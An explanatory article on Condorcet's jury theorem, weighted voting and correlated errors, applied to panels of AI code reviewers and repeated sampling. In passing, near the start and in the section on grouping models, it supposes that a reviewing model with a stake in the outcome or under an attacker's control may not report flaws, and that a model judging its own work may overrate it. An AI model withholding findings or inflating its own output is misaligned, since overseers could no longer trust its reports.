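# The Condorcet jury theorem, the diversity prediction theorem and groups of AI agents

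## Group judgement and the AI systems that rely on it

Group judgement means combining several answers to a question into one. For example, a software team might have three AI models each check a new AI-written function for flaws that an attacker could exploit, and block the function if at least two of them report a flaw. The team hopes that the majority will be right more often than any single model.

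That hope rests mostly on two mathematical results. Under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as more voters join. The diversity prediction theorem applies to numerical estimates, and relates the error of a group's average to the errors of its members and the spread of their estimates. Writers also often cite a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page to argue that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals.

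*Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combined three models that look for vulnerabilities in code, each trained on a different rendering of the same functions: the raw text, a tree of the code's grammatical parts, and a map of the order in which its steps can run. A two-out-of-three vote reached an accuracy of 0.75, about 2 per cent better than the raw-text model alone. Another rule for combining the same three answers gained about 5 per cent. It flagged a function whenever the raw-text model did, or whenever both of the others did.

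A majority of models deserves more trust than one model only if the question has a correct answer, each model is right more often than wrong on questions of that kind, and the models do not all make their mistakes on the same functions. Each model must also report what it finds, and a model that has a stake in the outcome or is under an attacker's control may not do so.

### Competence, independence and correlation

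A voter's competence is its probability of being right, either on one question or on average over a stated class of questions. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model recognises each of five kinds of flaw 95 per cent of the time and a sixth kind 5 per cent of the time. If the six kinds are equally common, its average competence is 80 per cent, but a vote among several such models will almost always miss the sixth kind. Average competence can also be close to one half. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI reviewer detected deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of 55.4 per cent.

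Independence means that one voter's being right or wrong says nothing about whether another is right. Take three independent models, each right 80 per cent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

A majority vote among three independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time is right almost 90 per cent of the time. If each model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when the voters are wrong more often than right.

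Error correlation is how strongly voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. To see its effect, suppose three models judge the same ten functions and each gets two wrong, scoring 80 per cent.

| Pattern of errors | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | Majority wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | none |
| Identical errors | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
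| Errors shared in pairs | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

If all three models make their errors on the same functions, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single model. If exactly two models share each error, the majority is wrong more often than any one model, because two wrong votes decide the outcome even when the third model is right. If the models' errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about one function in ten.

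Real models differ at least somewhat in which cases they get wrong. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several code models on the same set of vulnerable and harmless functions. The models had similar overall scores, but each correctly classified some functions that others got wrong.

Voters' judgements can be correlated even if the voters never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes: voters see the same evidence, share a language and methods, or work in the same noise and heat. Similarly, a misleading comment in the code could correlate the answers of three AI models that never see each other's work.

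This is why the theory also needs conditional independence, which means independence when certain facts, such as the question asked, are held fixed. Suppose a team puts many questions to one model and asks each of them ten times. Across all the questions, the ten answers are correlated, because a question that is hard on the first attempt is also hard on the tenth. But on any single question, with the prompt and settings unchanged, each answer is drawn independently and has the same chance of being right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that such draws are independent even on questions where the model does worse than chance. On those questions, extra draws make a wrong majority more likely.

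Independent voters often disagree even when their majority is very reliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61 per cent of cases. Unanimity is hard to interpret, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and correlated errors can make unanimous mistakes more common than they would be if the errors were independent.

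### Turning many answers into one

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns individual votes or estimates into one group answer. Majority rule picks the option with more than half the votes. With three or more options, there may be no majority, but plurality rule can still pick the option with the most votes. If seven models vote on the type of flaw, and three answer "memory leak", two "race condition" and two "buffer overflow", memory leak wins with fewer than half the votes. Plurality rule can also work with less competent voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that a large enough group of independent, equally competent voters will almost certainly pick the correct option under this rule if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one, even if each voter's chance of choosing correctly is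 below one half.

Some teams will want a stricter rule than a majority. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied groups of one to six models that judged AI-written database queries and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. They preferred unanimity because accepting a wrong query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, whereas rejecting a good one only sends it to a human. They also worried that a simple majority could amplify a bias that the judges share. Small unanimous groups of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still accepting many good ones, though the results depended heavily on which models were in the group.

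Suppose three independent judges each accept 80 per cent of correct queries and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Majority rule accepts 89.6 per cent of the correct queries and 10.4 per cent of the wrong ones. Requiring unanimity reduces the share of wrong queries accepted to 0.8 per cent, but it also rejects almost half of the correct ones.

Averaging applies when the answers are numbers. A model can give the probability that a function is vulnerable instead of a yes or no, and the verdict can then depend on whether votes are counted or probabilities are averaged. Suppose three models give 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40. Only one is above one half, so the result of a majority vote is "not vulnerable". The average is about 0.58, so the result of averaging is "vulnerable". Machine-learning researchers call the two methods hard and soft voting. Sun and colleagues compared them on groups of five copies of one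 model, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Soft voting generally did better, but neither method improved results on datasets where one class of function greatly outnumbered the other.

The classic example of a group estimate comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined 787 legible cards from the competition. He reported the median, or middle guess, as 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 per cent. Half of the individual guesses fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found small slips in the published figures. The median was 1,208 lb and the true weight was 1,197 lb. The mean of the guesses was also 1,197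 lb, so it had no error. This is a striking result, but it comes from a single competition, and an exact match is partly luck.

### Four ways to group AI models

An AI agent is a model set to work on a task, often in several steps and with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. An AI agent group, in the broadest sense, is any set of AI outputs that someone combines into one answer, even if they all come from a single model. Four arrangements are common:

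- In repeated sampling, a user puts the same question to one model several times, with randomness in its output, and combines the answers; self-consistency is the version that returns the most frequent answer.
- In a panel, different models answer the same question and an aggregation rule combines their answers.
- In a discussion, agents read one another's answers and may revise their own before the group settles on a result.
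- With AI judges, one or more models assess an output, usually another model's, and their verdicts help decide whether to accept it.

These arrangements can be combined. Ullah and Serwadda tested panels of AI judges, some of which included the model that had written the query, so that model voted on its own work. They reported results with and without self-judging, because a model may rate its own output too highly.

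*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* says that using one model to grade another's output is "now routine", but also notes that repeated runs of the same judge disagree and that the wording of the prompt can change a verdict. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) examines workflows in which one model drafts a program and another reviews it. The paper evaluates a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts the errors the reviewer fixes separately from the ones it introduces. This is a sensible standard because a reviewer can write plausible comments and still break working code.

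### Base models and shared faults

A developer makes a base model by training a neural network on a vast body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. This first stage of training is usually the most expensive. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways, and companies build agents on the result by adding prompts, tools and stored information. Two agents with different names and job descriptions may therefore run on the same base model.

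Agents that share a base model may also share faults that come from its training. If the training text contained few examples of a certain flaw, or many that presented it as good practice, an agent prompted as a "security expert" and one prompted as a "careful tester" are both likely to miss it. The base model is then a common cause of their votes, as a lying witness is for a human jury. A new prompt may change what an agent looks for, but it does not supply knowledge that the base model never acquired. Using several base models helps only to the extent that they differ, and developers train on much of the same public text.

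*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using copies from one model family makes a group's failures worse. It cites a study of test-writing in which AI verifiers' errors were tightly clustered, while human errors were widely spread. However, a shared origin does not make errors identical. When Sun and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at different points in its further training, each version caught some vulnerable functions that the others missed. One has to measure how much the errors of actual models overlap.

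### Questions with a correct answer

All of these theorems require a question whose answer is right or wrong regardless of who votes or how the group counts the votes. Whether two drugs interact is such a question. Sasahara and colleagues argue that whether a policy is fair typically is not, and that an AI system alone should not decide which kind of question it is facing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more readily allows moral questions, provided that some standard of correctness exists before the group decides.

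The theorems don't cover conflicts of preference. Suppose three programmers are choosing a language for a project. One ranks the options Python, Rust, Go; another Rust, Go, Python; and the third Go, Python, Rust. Two prefer Python to Rust, two prefer Rust to Go, and two prefer Go to Python. None of them is mistaken, so there is no error for a vote to correct, and the idea of competence doesn't apply.

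In the code example, the question "is this function safe?" is vague, even though it looks factual, because it doesn't specify the attacker or the system the function runs on. Until someone specifies these, two models may disagree because they are answering different questions. Ullah and Serwadda removed the vagueness by running every query on ten separately generated databases and counting it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. Most real code has no such reference to compare it with, so it is hard to know how competent its reviewers are.

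The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, also began with the idea of a correct decision when he applied probability theory to voting in his *Essai* of 1785. Swetz and Barnett explain in *Mathematical Treasures* that he considered a jury's verdict correct if it matched the defendant's guilt or innocence, and an election's result correct if it was the candidate or law that best served the common good. Urken notes in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that Condorcet repeatedly ranked voters' competence above every other factor, and that he also considered voters who influence one another, voters who act in bad faith, and the custom of counting relatives' votes as one.

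## Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about a group that chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. In its modern form it has four premises:

- The number of voters, n, is odd, so there can be no tie.
- Every voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which lies between one half and 1.
- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.
- The group adopts the option with more than half the votes.

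Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right each time the group grows to the next odd number, and the probability that it is right tends to 1 as n grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate claims, increasing reliability and infallibility. When voters differ in competence, the second can hold while the first fails.

Restricting the theorem to odd groups loses little generality, because an even group that breaks ties with a fair coin is exactly as accurate as an odd group with one fewer voter. Adding a fourth code reviewer to three equally competent ones therefore doesn't make their majority vote more accurate, but adding a fifth as well does.

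### How accurate is the majority?

The majority is right whenever at least (n + 1)/2 voters are right. There are C(n, h) ways to choose which h of the n voters are right, and each has probability pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Adding up all the cases with a correct majority gives

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three voters and p = 0.6, the probability that the majority is correct is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The table shows how this probability changes with competence and group size. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives the values for competences of 0.51 and 0.6 in groups of 11 or more. The other values come from the same formula.

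| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.021 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.988 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Voters who are barely better than chance make a nearly infallible crowd only if the crowd is very large, a condition that summaries of the theorem often omit. In List and Goodin's calculations, when each voter has a competence of 0.51, the majority of 1,001 voters is right with a probability of only 0.737. At a competence of 0.8, 13 voters are enough to pass 0.99, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*.

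### Why larger groups do better

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of independent voters grows, the share of correct votes settles close to p, each voter's probability of being correct. Since p is above one half, the share eventually is too, and the majority is right.

Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its average, turns this into a short proof. The number of correct votes has mean np and variance np(1 − p). For the majority to be wrong, the share of correct votes must fall short of p by at least p − ½. The inequality then gives

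probability of a wrong majority ≤ p(1 − p) / [n(p − ½)²].

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, which is enough to prove the limit. The bound is crude, however. For p = 0.6 it equals 24/n, so with 101 voters it guarantees an error rate no higher than 24 per cent, while the true rate is about 2 per cent.

Showing that accuracy rises at every step takes a different argument. Suppose two voters join an odd group. They can change the outcome only if the original vote was as close as possible. If the correct side was one vote short of a majority, two correct newcomers rescue it. If it had a majority of one, two mistaken newcomers overturn it. Write k for the smallest majority of the original group, (n + 1)/2. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of an upset comes to

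P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, k) [p(1 − p)]ᵏ (2p − 1).

Every factor on the right-hand side is positive except possibly 2p − 1, which is positive exactly when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, going from three voters to five raises the majority's accuracy by 3 × 0.24² × 0.2, or about 0.035, from 0.648 to 0.683. The gains get smaller as the group grows because close votes become rarer.

If p is below one half, 2p − 1 is negative and each new pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right. In the table, a majority of 101 voters with a competence of 0.4 is right about 2 per cent of the time, which is how often it would be wrong if their competence were 0.6. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether competence is above or below one half. Goodin points out that if a large group of independent voters splits 60 to 40, their average competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4, and one still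 has to decide which. A team that polls an AI model a hundred times has the same problem, and can only solve it by testing the model on questions with known answers.

### When one voter is better than the rest

Real reviewers are rarely equally good. Take three independent ones with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right in three kinds of case:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
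- The best reviewer and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- Only the two weaker reviewers are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The total is 0.792, so the team would do better to ignore the two weaker reviewers and rely on the best one, who is right 90 per cent of the time.

Feld and Grofman report in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* that adding voters can make a majority more accurate than the first voter alone, even when every added voter is less competent than the first. In the present example, the two extra reviewers would each need a competence above 0.75 for the majority to be more accurate than the best reviewer alone. At exactly 0.75 the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the best reviewer, and at 0.8 it is right 92.8 per cent.

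A team that knows how competent each member is can give their votes different weights instead of counting everyone equally or dismissing some members. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied which rule is best for people who share a goal but differ in ability. The best rule gives each vote a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same rule, which Shapley had proved in 1979. Grofman and colleagues trace it further back, to a 1961 dissertation on reliable digital systems and to early books on machine learning.

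The derivation needs only Bayes' rule. Suppose that options A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, that votes are independent, and that each voter is equally competent whichever option is correct. A vote for A from a voter with competence p is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. A vote for B shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction. Because the votes are independent, the factors multiply, and A is the likelier answer if

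Σ log(p/(1 − p)) over those who voted A > Σ log(p/(1 − p)) over those who voted B.

Under these assumptions, this weighted majority picks the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule is right more often.

For the three reviewers, the natural logarithms give weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker reviewers have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the best one. Under the optimal rule, the best reviewer therefore makes every decision, and the group's accuracy is 0.9.

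Other groups should use everyone's votes. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best voters alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time. Under the optimal weights, the two best voters decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. This raises accuracy to 92.7 per cent.

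A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, so it stays the same when others join or leave, although the voter's influence may change a lot. The weights also don't have to be exact, which helps a team that has to estimate competence from past answers. In the five-voter example, Shapley and Grofman show that (0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16) and (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) produce the same decision for every pattern of votes.

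A voter with a competence of one half gets a weight of zero, and a voter with a lower competence gets a negative weight. Romaniega Sancho (2021) notes in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a negative weight reverses the person's vote. His own proposal for elections avoids this by giving every voter a weight of at least one. Reversing the vote of a piece of software raises no comparable objection, but it requires good evidence that the software is worse than chance on the relevant questions.

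If one option is more likely from the start, its prior odds count as an extra vote. Suppose only one function in ten contains a flaw. The odds against a flaw are 9 to 1, which exactly cancels a report of a flaw from a reviewer with a competence of 0.9. After that report, the team should treat a flaw and no flaw as equally likely until it hears from someone else. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush also let the decision maker's preferences affect the rule, which matters when missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm.

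When all voters have competence p, the odds that the majority in a particular vote is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its winning margin. These odds depend on the margin in votes, not on the size of the group. At p = 0.6, the majority is about 77 per cent likely to be right in both a 7–4 vote and a 52–49 vote.

When everyone is equally competent, a larger majority is therefore more likely to be right. Grofman and colleagues report that this also holds when competence varies, if each voter is better than chance, but that it can fail if one is not. In their example, two voters have a competence of 0.8 and a third is always wrong. A unanimous vote is then always wrong, while a two-to-one vote is right two times in three.

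### Which conclusion survives unequal competence?

Adding reviewers does not always make the majority more reliable. If pairs of reviewers with a competence of 0.6 join the reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy drops to 0.792 with the first pair and 0.786 with the second. It then climbs, but passes 0.9 again only when 32 of the weaker reviewers have joined. It continues towards 1 as more join, so the theorem's limit still holds in this case.

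Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, credit Boland and, separately, Owen, Grofman and Feld with showing in 1989 that the probability of a correct majority still approaches one as a group of independent voters grows, provided their average competence converges to a value above one half. Some voters may be worse than chance. In a small group, however, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28, which average 0.52, whose majority is right only 48 per cent of the time.

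The theorem's conclusion can fail even when every voter is better than chance, because competence may fall towards one half as the group grows. Paroush (1998) emphasises this danger in *Stay away from fair coins*. Suppose voter i has a competence of ½ + 1/(i + 2), so that the first four voters have competences of 0.83, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.67. The majority in a group of about 10,000 such voters is right only about 57 per cent of the time, and larger groups get still closer to one half.

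Berend and Paroush found exactly how much competence the limit requires. If p̄ is the average competence of the first n voters, then in all practical cases the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

(p̄ − ½)√n → ∞.

"Practical" here means that some fixed proportion of voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. The square root comes from chance variation. The expected number of correct votes exceeds half the total by n(p̄ − ½), while the actual number typically differs from the expected number by an amount proportional to √n. The expected lead must grow faster than this variation, so average competence can fall towards one half as long as p̄ − ½ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

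Romaniega Sancho uses this condition to argue that nobody should assume without evidence that the limit holds. He imagines drawing each voter's competence at random from a distribution with a mean of one half, which favours neither competence nor incompetence. The average competence then approaches one half too quickly for the limit to hold, so it fails with probability 1. Evidence that shifts the distribution towards competence can reverse the result. The argument depends on drawing a separate competence for each voter. If all voters share one unknown competence, as repeated samples from one model on one question do, the limit holds whenever that competence is above one half.

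Reliability can still increase with group size if membership doesn't depend on competence. Larger groups then need not have worse members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. When a team picks reviewers at random from a very large pool, each reviewer's expected competence is the pool's average, and Condorcet's original theorem applies to that average. The problem arises when a team recruits its best reviewer first and then works down the list.

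### More than two options

List and Goodin's theorem applies to plurality rule. Suppose voters are independent and equally competent, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Then the correct option is the most likely winner at every group size, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the group grows.

The proof of the first part takes any vote count in which a wrong option wins and swaps that option's total with the correct option's. The correct option now wins, and the new count is more probable than the old one because the larger total belongs to the option a voter is more likely to choose. Every count in which that wrong option wins therefore has a more probable counterpart in which the correct option wins. The second part again follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of voters grows, each option's share of the vote approaches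 the probability that a voter chooses it, and this probability is highest for the correct option.

How quickly this happens depends on the lead over the strongest rival. These are List and Goodin's figures for the probability that the correct option wins outright, with a tie counted as a failure:

| Chance of voting for the correct option | Chances for the wrong options | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
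|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 |
| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 |
| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 |

The voters in the last row are individually the least likely to be right, but their errors are the most scattered, and they do best in the larger groups.

List and Goodin also tested rules that require voters to rank all the options, and concluded that plurality rule does almost as well once a group has about 50 members. But their results show a larger gap in close contests. With 51 voters, each with a 0.40 chance of favouring the correct option and a 0.30 chance of favouring each of the other two, plurality rule finds the correct option with a probability of 0.666, compared with 0.737 to 0.775 for the ranking rules.

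The plurality version suits AI models that write their own answers instead of choosing between two. A model might solve a hard arithmetic problem only 35 per cent of the time and still be useful under self-consistency, if its mistakes produce many different numbers. The correct answer is then its most common one, and repeated sampling will find it. The count must treat equivalent answers as the same, however. If the model writes "0.5" in 20 per cent of its samples, "1/2" in another 20 per cent and the same wrong number in 30 per cent, a count that separates the two correct forms will tend to pick the wrong number.

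If the most likely answer is wrong, extra samples raise its chance of winning as quickly as they would for a correct answer. If the first row of the table is reversed, so that a wrong answer has a chance of 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, the wrong answer wins outright 69 per cent of the time with 101 samples and 96.5 per cent of the time with 1,001.

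## Why independence and competence are hard to have together

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each is right more often than wrong. Each premise can be reasonable on its own, but for most questions the two are hard to defend together. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that whether a premise is justified depends on the notion of probability, and that no notion justifies both.

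### Correlation without communication

A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't make the votes independent. Suppose a model reviews functions and answers "flaw" or "no flaw". 70 per cent of the functions are plainly written, and each answer about them has a 0.8 probability of being right. The other 30 per cent contain a misleading comment, which lowers the probability to 0.3. The model's average competence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

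Two separate answers about the same randomly chosen function are correlated. If the first is right, the probability that the function is plain rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and the second answer is right with a probability of 0.73. If the first is wrong, the probability that the function is plain falls to 0.40, and the second answer is right with a probability of 0.50. The correlation between the two answers is the difference between 0.73 and 0.50, or 0.23.

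The misleading comment is a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same explanation for why common causes usually make votes positively correlated. A correct vote is a sign that the shared circumstances favour the truth, so other votes are more likely to be correct too, while a mistake is a sign that they don't, so other mistakes are more likely.

The correct answer can itself correlate the votes, because some answers are easier to detect than others. In a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of Social Epistemology*, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a court where guilt is easier to detect than innocence. Jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent.

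The usual remedy for dependence is to hold the common causes fixed. Events that don't influence one another are then independent, a principle that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. For example, among functions with a misleading comment, each answer is right with probability 0.3, whatever the other answers are.

### How much should one hold fixed?

Holding more facts fixed makes independence easier to defend but competence harder. If we hold no facts fixed and average over all questions, voters are plausibly right more often than wrong, but their votes are correlated because they share evidence and circumstances.

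If we hold only the correct answer fixed, we remove the correlation that arises when guilt is easier to detect than innocence, but jurors who hear the same lying witness will still tend to be wrong together. Independence is plausible only if we also hold fixed everything else the voters share, including the witness.

Some of the resulting classes of question contain only misleading cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. A juror in a trial like this rarely gets the verdict right, and might do so, for instance, by not paying attention to the evidence. Such trials are uncommon, so they hardly affect a juror's average competence. But if the premise is that competence is above one half whatever the facts are, it must hold for these trials too.

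| Facts held fixed | Independence | Competence above one half |
|---|---|---|
| None | Implausible | Plausible for similar voters |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible for similar voters |
| The whole problem, with all common causes | Plausible | Implausible |

Independence and competence can hold together in principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible example. Several doctors each run their own test on the same patient, share no information and judge only by their own result. If each test is right more often than wrong, whether or not the patient is ill, both premises hold. Ten answers from one model about one function do not fit this example, because they all depend on the same code and training.

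Someone who asks a model the same question many times has fixed the facts, so independence holds. Competence is above one half only if the question doesn't mislead the model, and the user usually doesn't know whether it does.

### Two revised theorems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states two theorems that make the choice of facts explicit. Both use a variable x for the facts held fixed, which may be the correct answer alone or all the common causes. The Conditional Jury Theorem has two premises:

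- For every value of x, the voters are right or wrong independently.
- For every value of x, all voters have the same competence, and it is above one half.

The majority's accuracy then rises each time an odd-sized group gains two members, and it tends to 1, as in Condorcet's theorem. If x has only one possible value, the two theorems are identical.

The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem allows for misleading facts. It still assumes that voters are independent and equally competent given x, but it replaces the premise that their competence exceeds one half with a weaker one, "tendency to competence". Competence may fall below one half for some values of x, provided that for every ε > 0, it is at least as likely to be ½ + ε as ½ − ε. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as likely as one of 0.3.

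Under these premises, the majority's accuracy never falls as an odd group grows, and it tends to

P(competence > ½) + ½ P(competence = ½).

The limit is the probability that the facts favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral. It is below 1 unless competence is above one half for every value of x. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) summarises the result as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

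The limit takes this form because, for any given facts, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if competence on those facts is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. If competence is exactly one half, the majority of a group with an odd number of members is right half the time.

Tendency to competence keeps accuracy from falling as the group grows. As in Condorcet's theorem, adding two voters changes accuracy in proportion to [p(1 − p)]ᵏ(2p − 1), where k is the smallest majority of the original group. The product p(1 − p) is ¼ − ε² at both ½ + ε and ½ − ε, so the gain at the higher competence equals the loss at the lower one. If the higher competence is at least as common as the lower one, the losses can't outweigh the gains.

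In Condorcet's theorem, a very large group is almost certain to be right if its voters have any fixed competence above one half, so training them seems pointless. In the revised theorem, the group's accuracy approaches a limit that depends on how often the facts mislead the voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore say that the revised theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation. In the code example, deleting misleading comments could raise the limit, but asking the model more often could not.

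### When more votes lower accuracy

Accuracy can also rise at first and then fall. The table shows how often a majority of the code reviewer's answers is right:

| Votes | Plain functions (70%) | Misleading functions (30%) | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.716 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.707 |
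| 101 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.700 |

Condorcet's original theorem, applied to the average competence of 0.65, would give an accuracy of 0.83 with nine votes and about 0.999 with 101.

The first few extra votes help more on the plain functions than they hurt on the misleading ones. But a competence of 0.3 is closer to one half than 0.8 is, so votes on the misleading functions stay close for longer, and extra votes keep changing the outcome. Going from 2k − 1 votes to 2k + 1 gains accuracy in proportion to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.16ᵏ on the plain functions and loses it in proportion to 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.21ᵏ on the misleading ones. The gain is larger up to k = 4, the step from seven votes to nine. After that the loss is larger, and accuracy falls towards 0.70, the share of functions on which the model is right more often than wrong.

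The Competence-Sensitive theorem doesn't rule this out, because the example violates tendency to competence. The model's competence is 0.3 on 30 per cent of functions but never 0.7. The other premises hold, because the answers for a given function are independent and equally likely to be right.

A worse model could satisfy the theorem. If competence on the misleading functions were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the competence equally far above one half would be 0.8, which is more common. Accuracy would then start at 0.62 and rise steadily towards the same limit of 0.70. A curve that keeps rising therefore doesn't indicate a better reviewer.

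### One model, two correlations

Reports on repeated sampling can give very different figures for how correlated a model's answers are, and the figures can all be right, because the correlation is zero for a fixed question but not across questions of varying difficulty. If s is average competence, the correlation across questions is

ρ = (variance of competence across questions) / [s(1 − s)].

For the code reviewer, the correlation across questions is 0.0525/0.2275, or 0.23, as before. If a model instead had a competence of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, the correlation across questions would be 0.96, although it would still be zero on each question.

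Bay and Yearick (2026) measured both the correlation across problems and the correlation for a fixed problem in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They used public records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answering 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. The correlation across problems was about 0.40. To estimate the correlation for a fixed problem, they checked whether the model's success rate on that problem shifted between sessions by more than chance would explain. The shifts barely exceeded chance, and the estimate was 0.0007. In records from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, the correlation across problems ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 on two mathematics benchmarks.

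Neither correlation determines how accurate a large vote can become. Suppose a model has a competence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest. The correlation across questions is 0.12, yet the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as votes are added, because competence is above one half on every question.

### The modal ceiling

With enough samples, self-consistency settles on the model's most frequent answer to a question, the modal answer, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

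Across the 500 problems, a single answer was right about 27 per cent of the time. Voting raised this to 45 per cent, with accuracy levelling off at about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, so more than half of the successful votes were on problems where most of its answers were wrong. The correct answer won those votes because the wrong answers were scattered and no single one was as common.

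The model answered 88 per cent of the problems correctly at least once, almost twice as many as voting got right. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, as tests sometimes can for code, extra samples keep helping because one success is enough. Without such a check, someone has to choose among the answers, and a vote will select the most common one.

Despite their paper's title, Bay and Yearick found that voting improved average accuracy wherever they could measure it. On primary-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 77 to 87 per cent and that of Llama-3-70B from 93 to 97 per cent. Voting lowered accuracy only on questions where the most common answer was wrong.

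They also suggest stopping once the number of samples is of the same order as the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. This can be far too few samples if two answers are almost tied. If a model gives the correct answer 51 per cent of the time and a single wrong one 49 per cent, the effective number of answers is about two, but even a majority vote over 1,001 samples is correct only about 74 per cent of the time.

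### Voting on hard science questions

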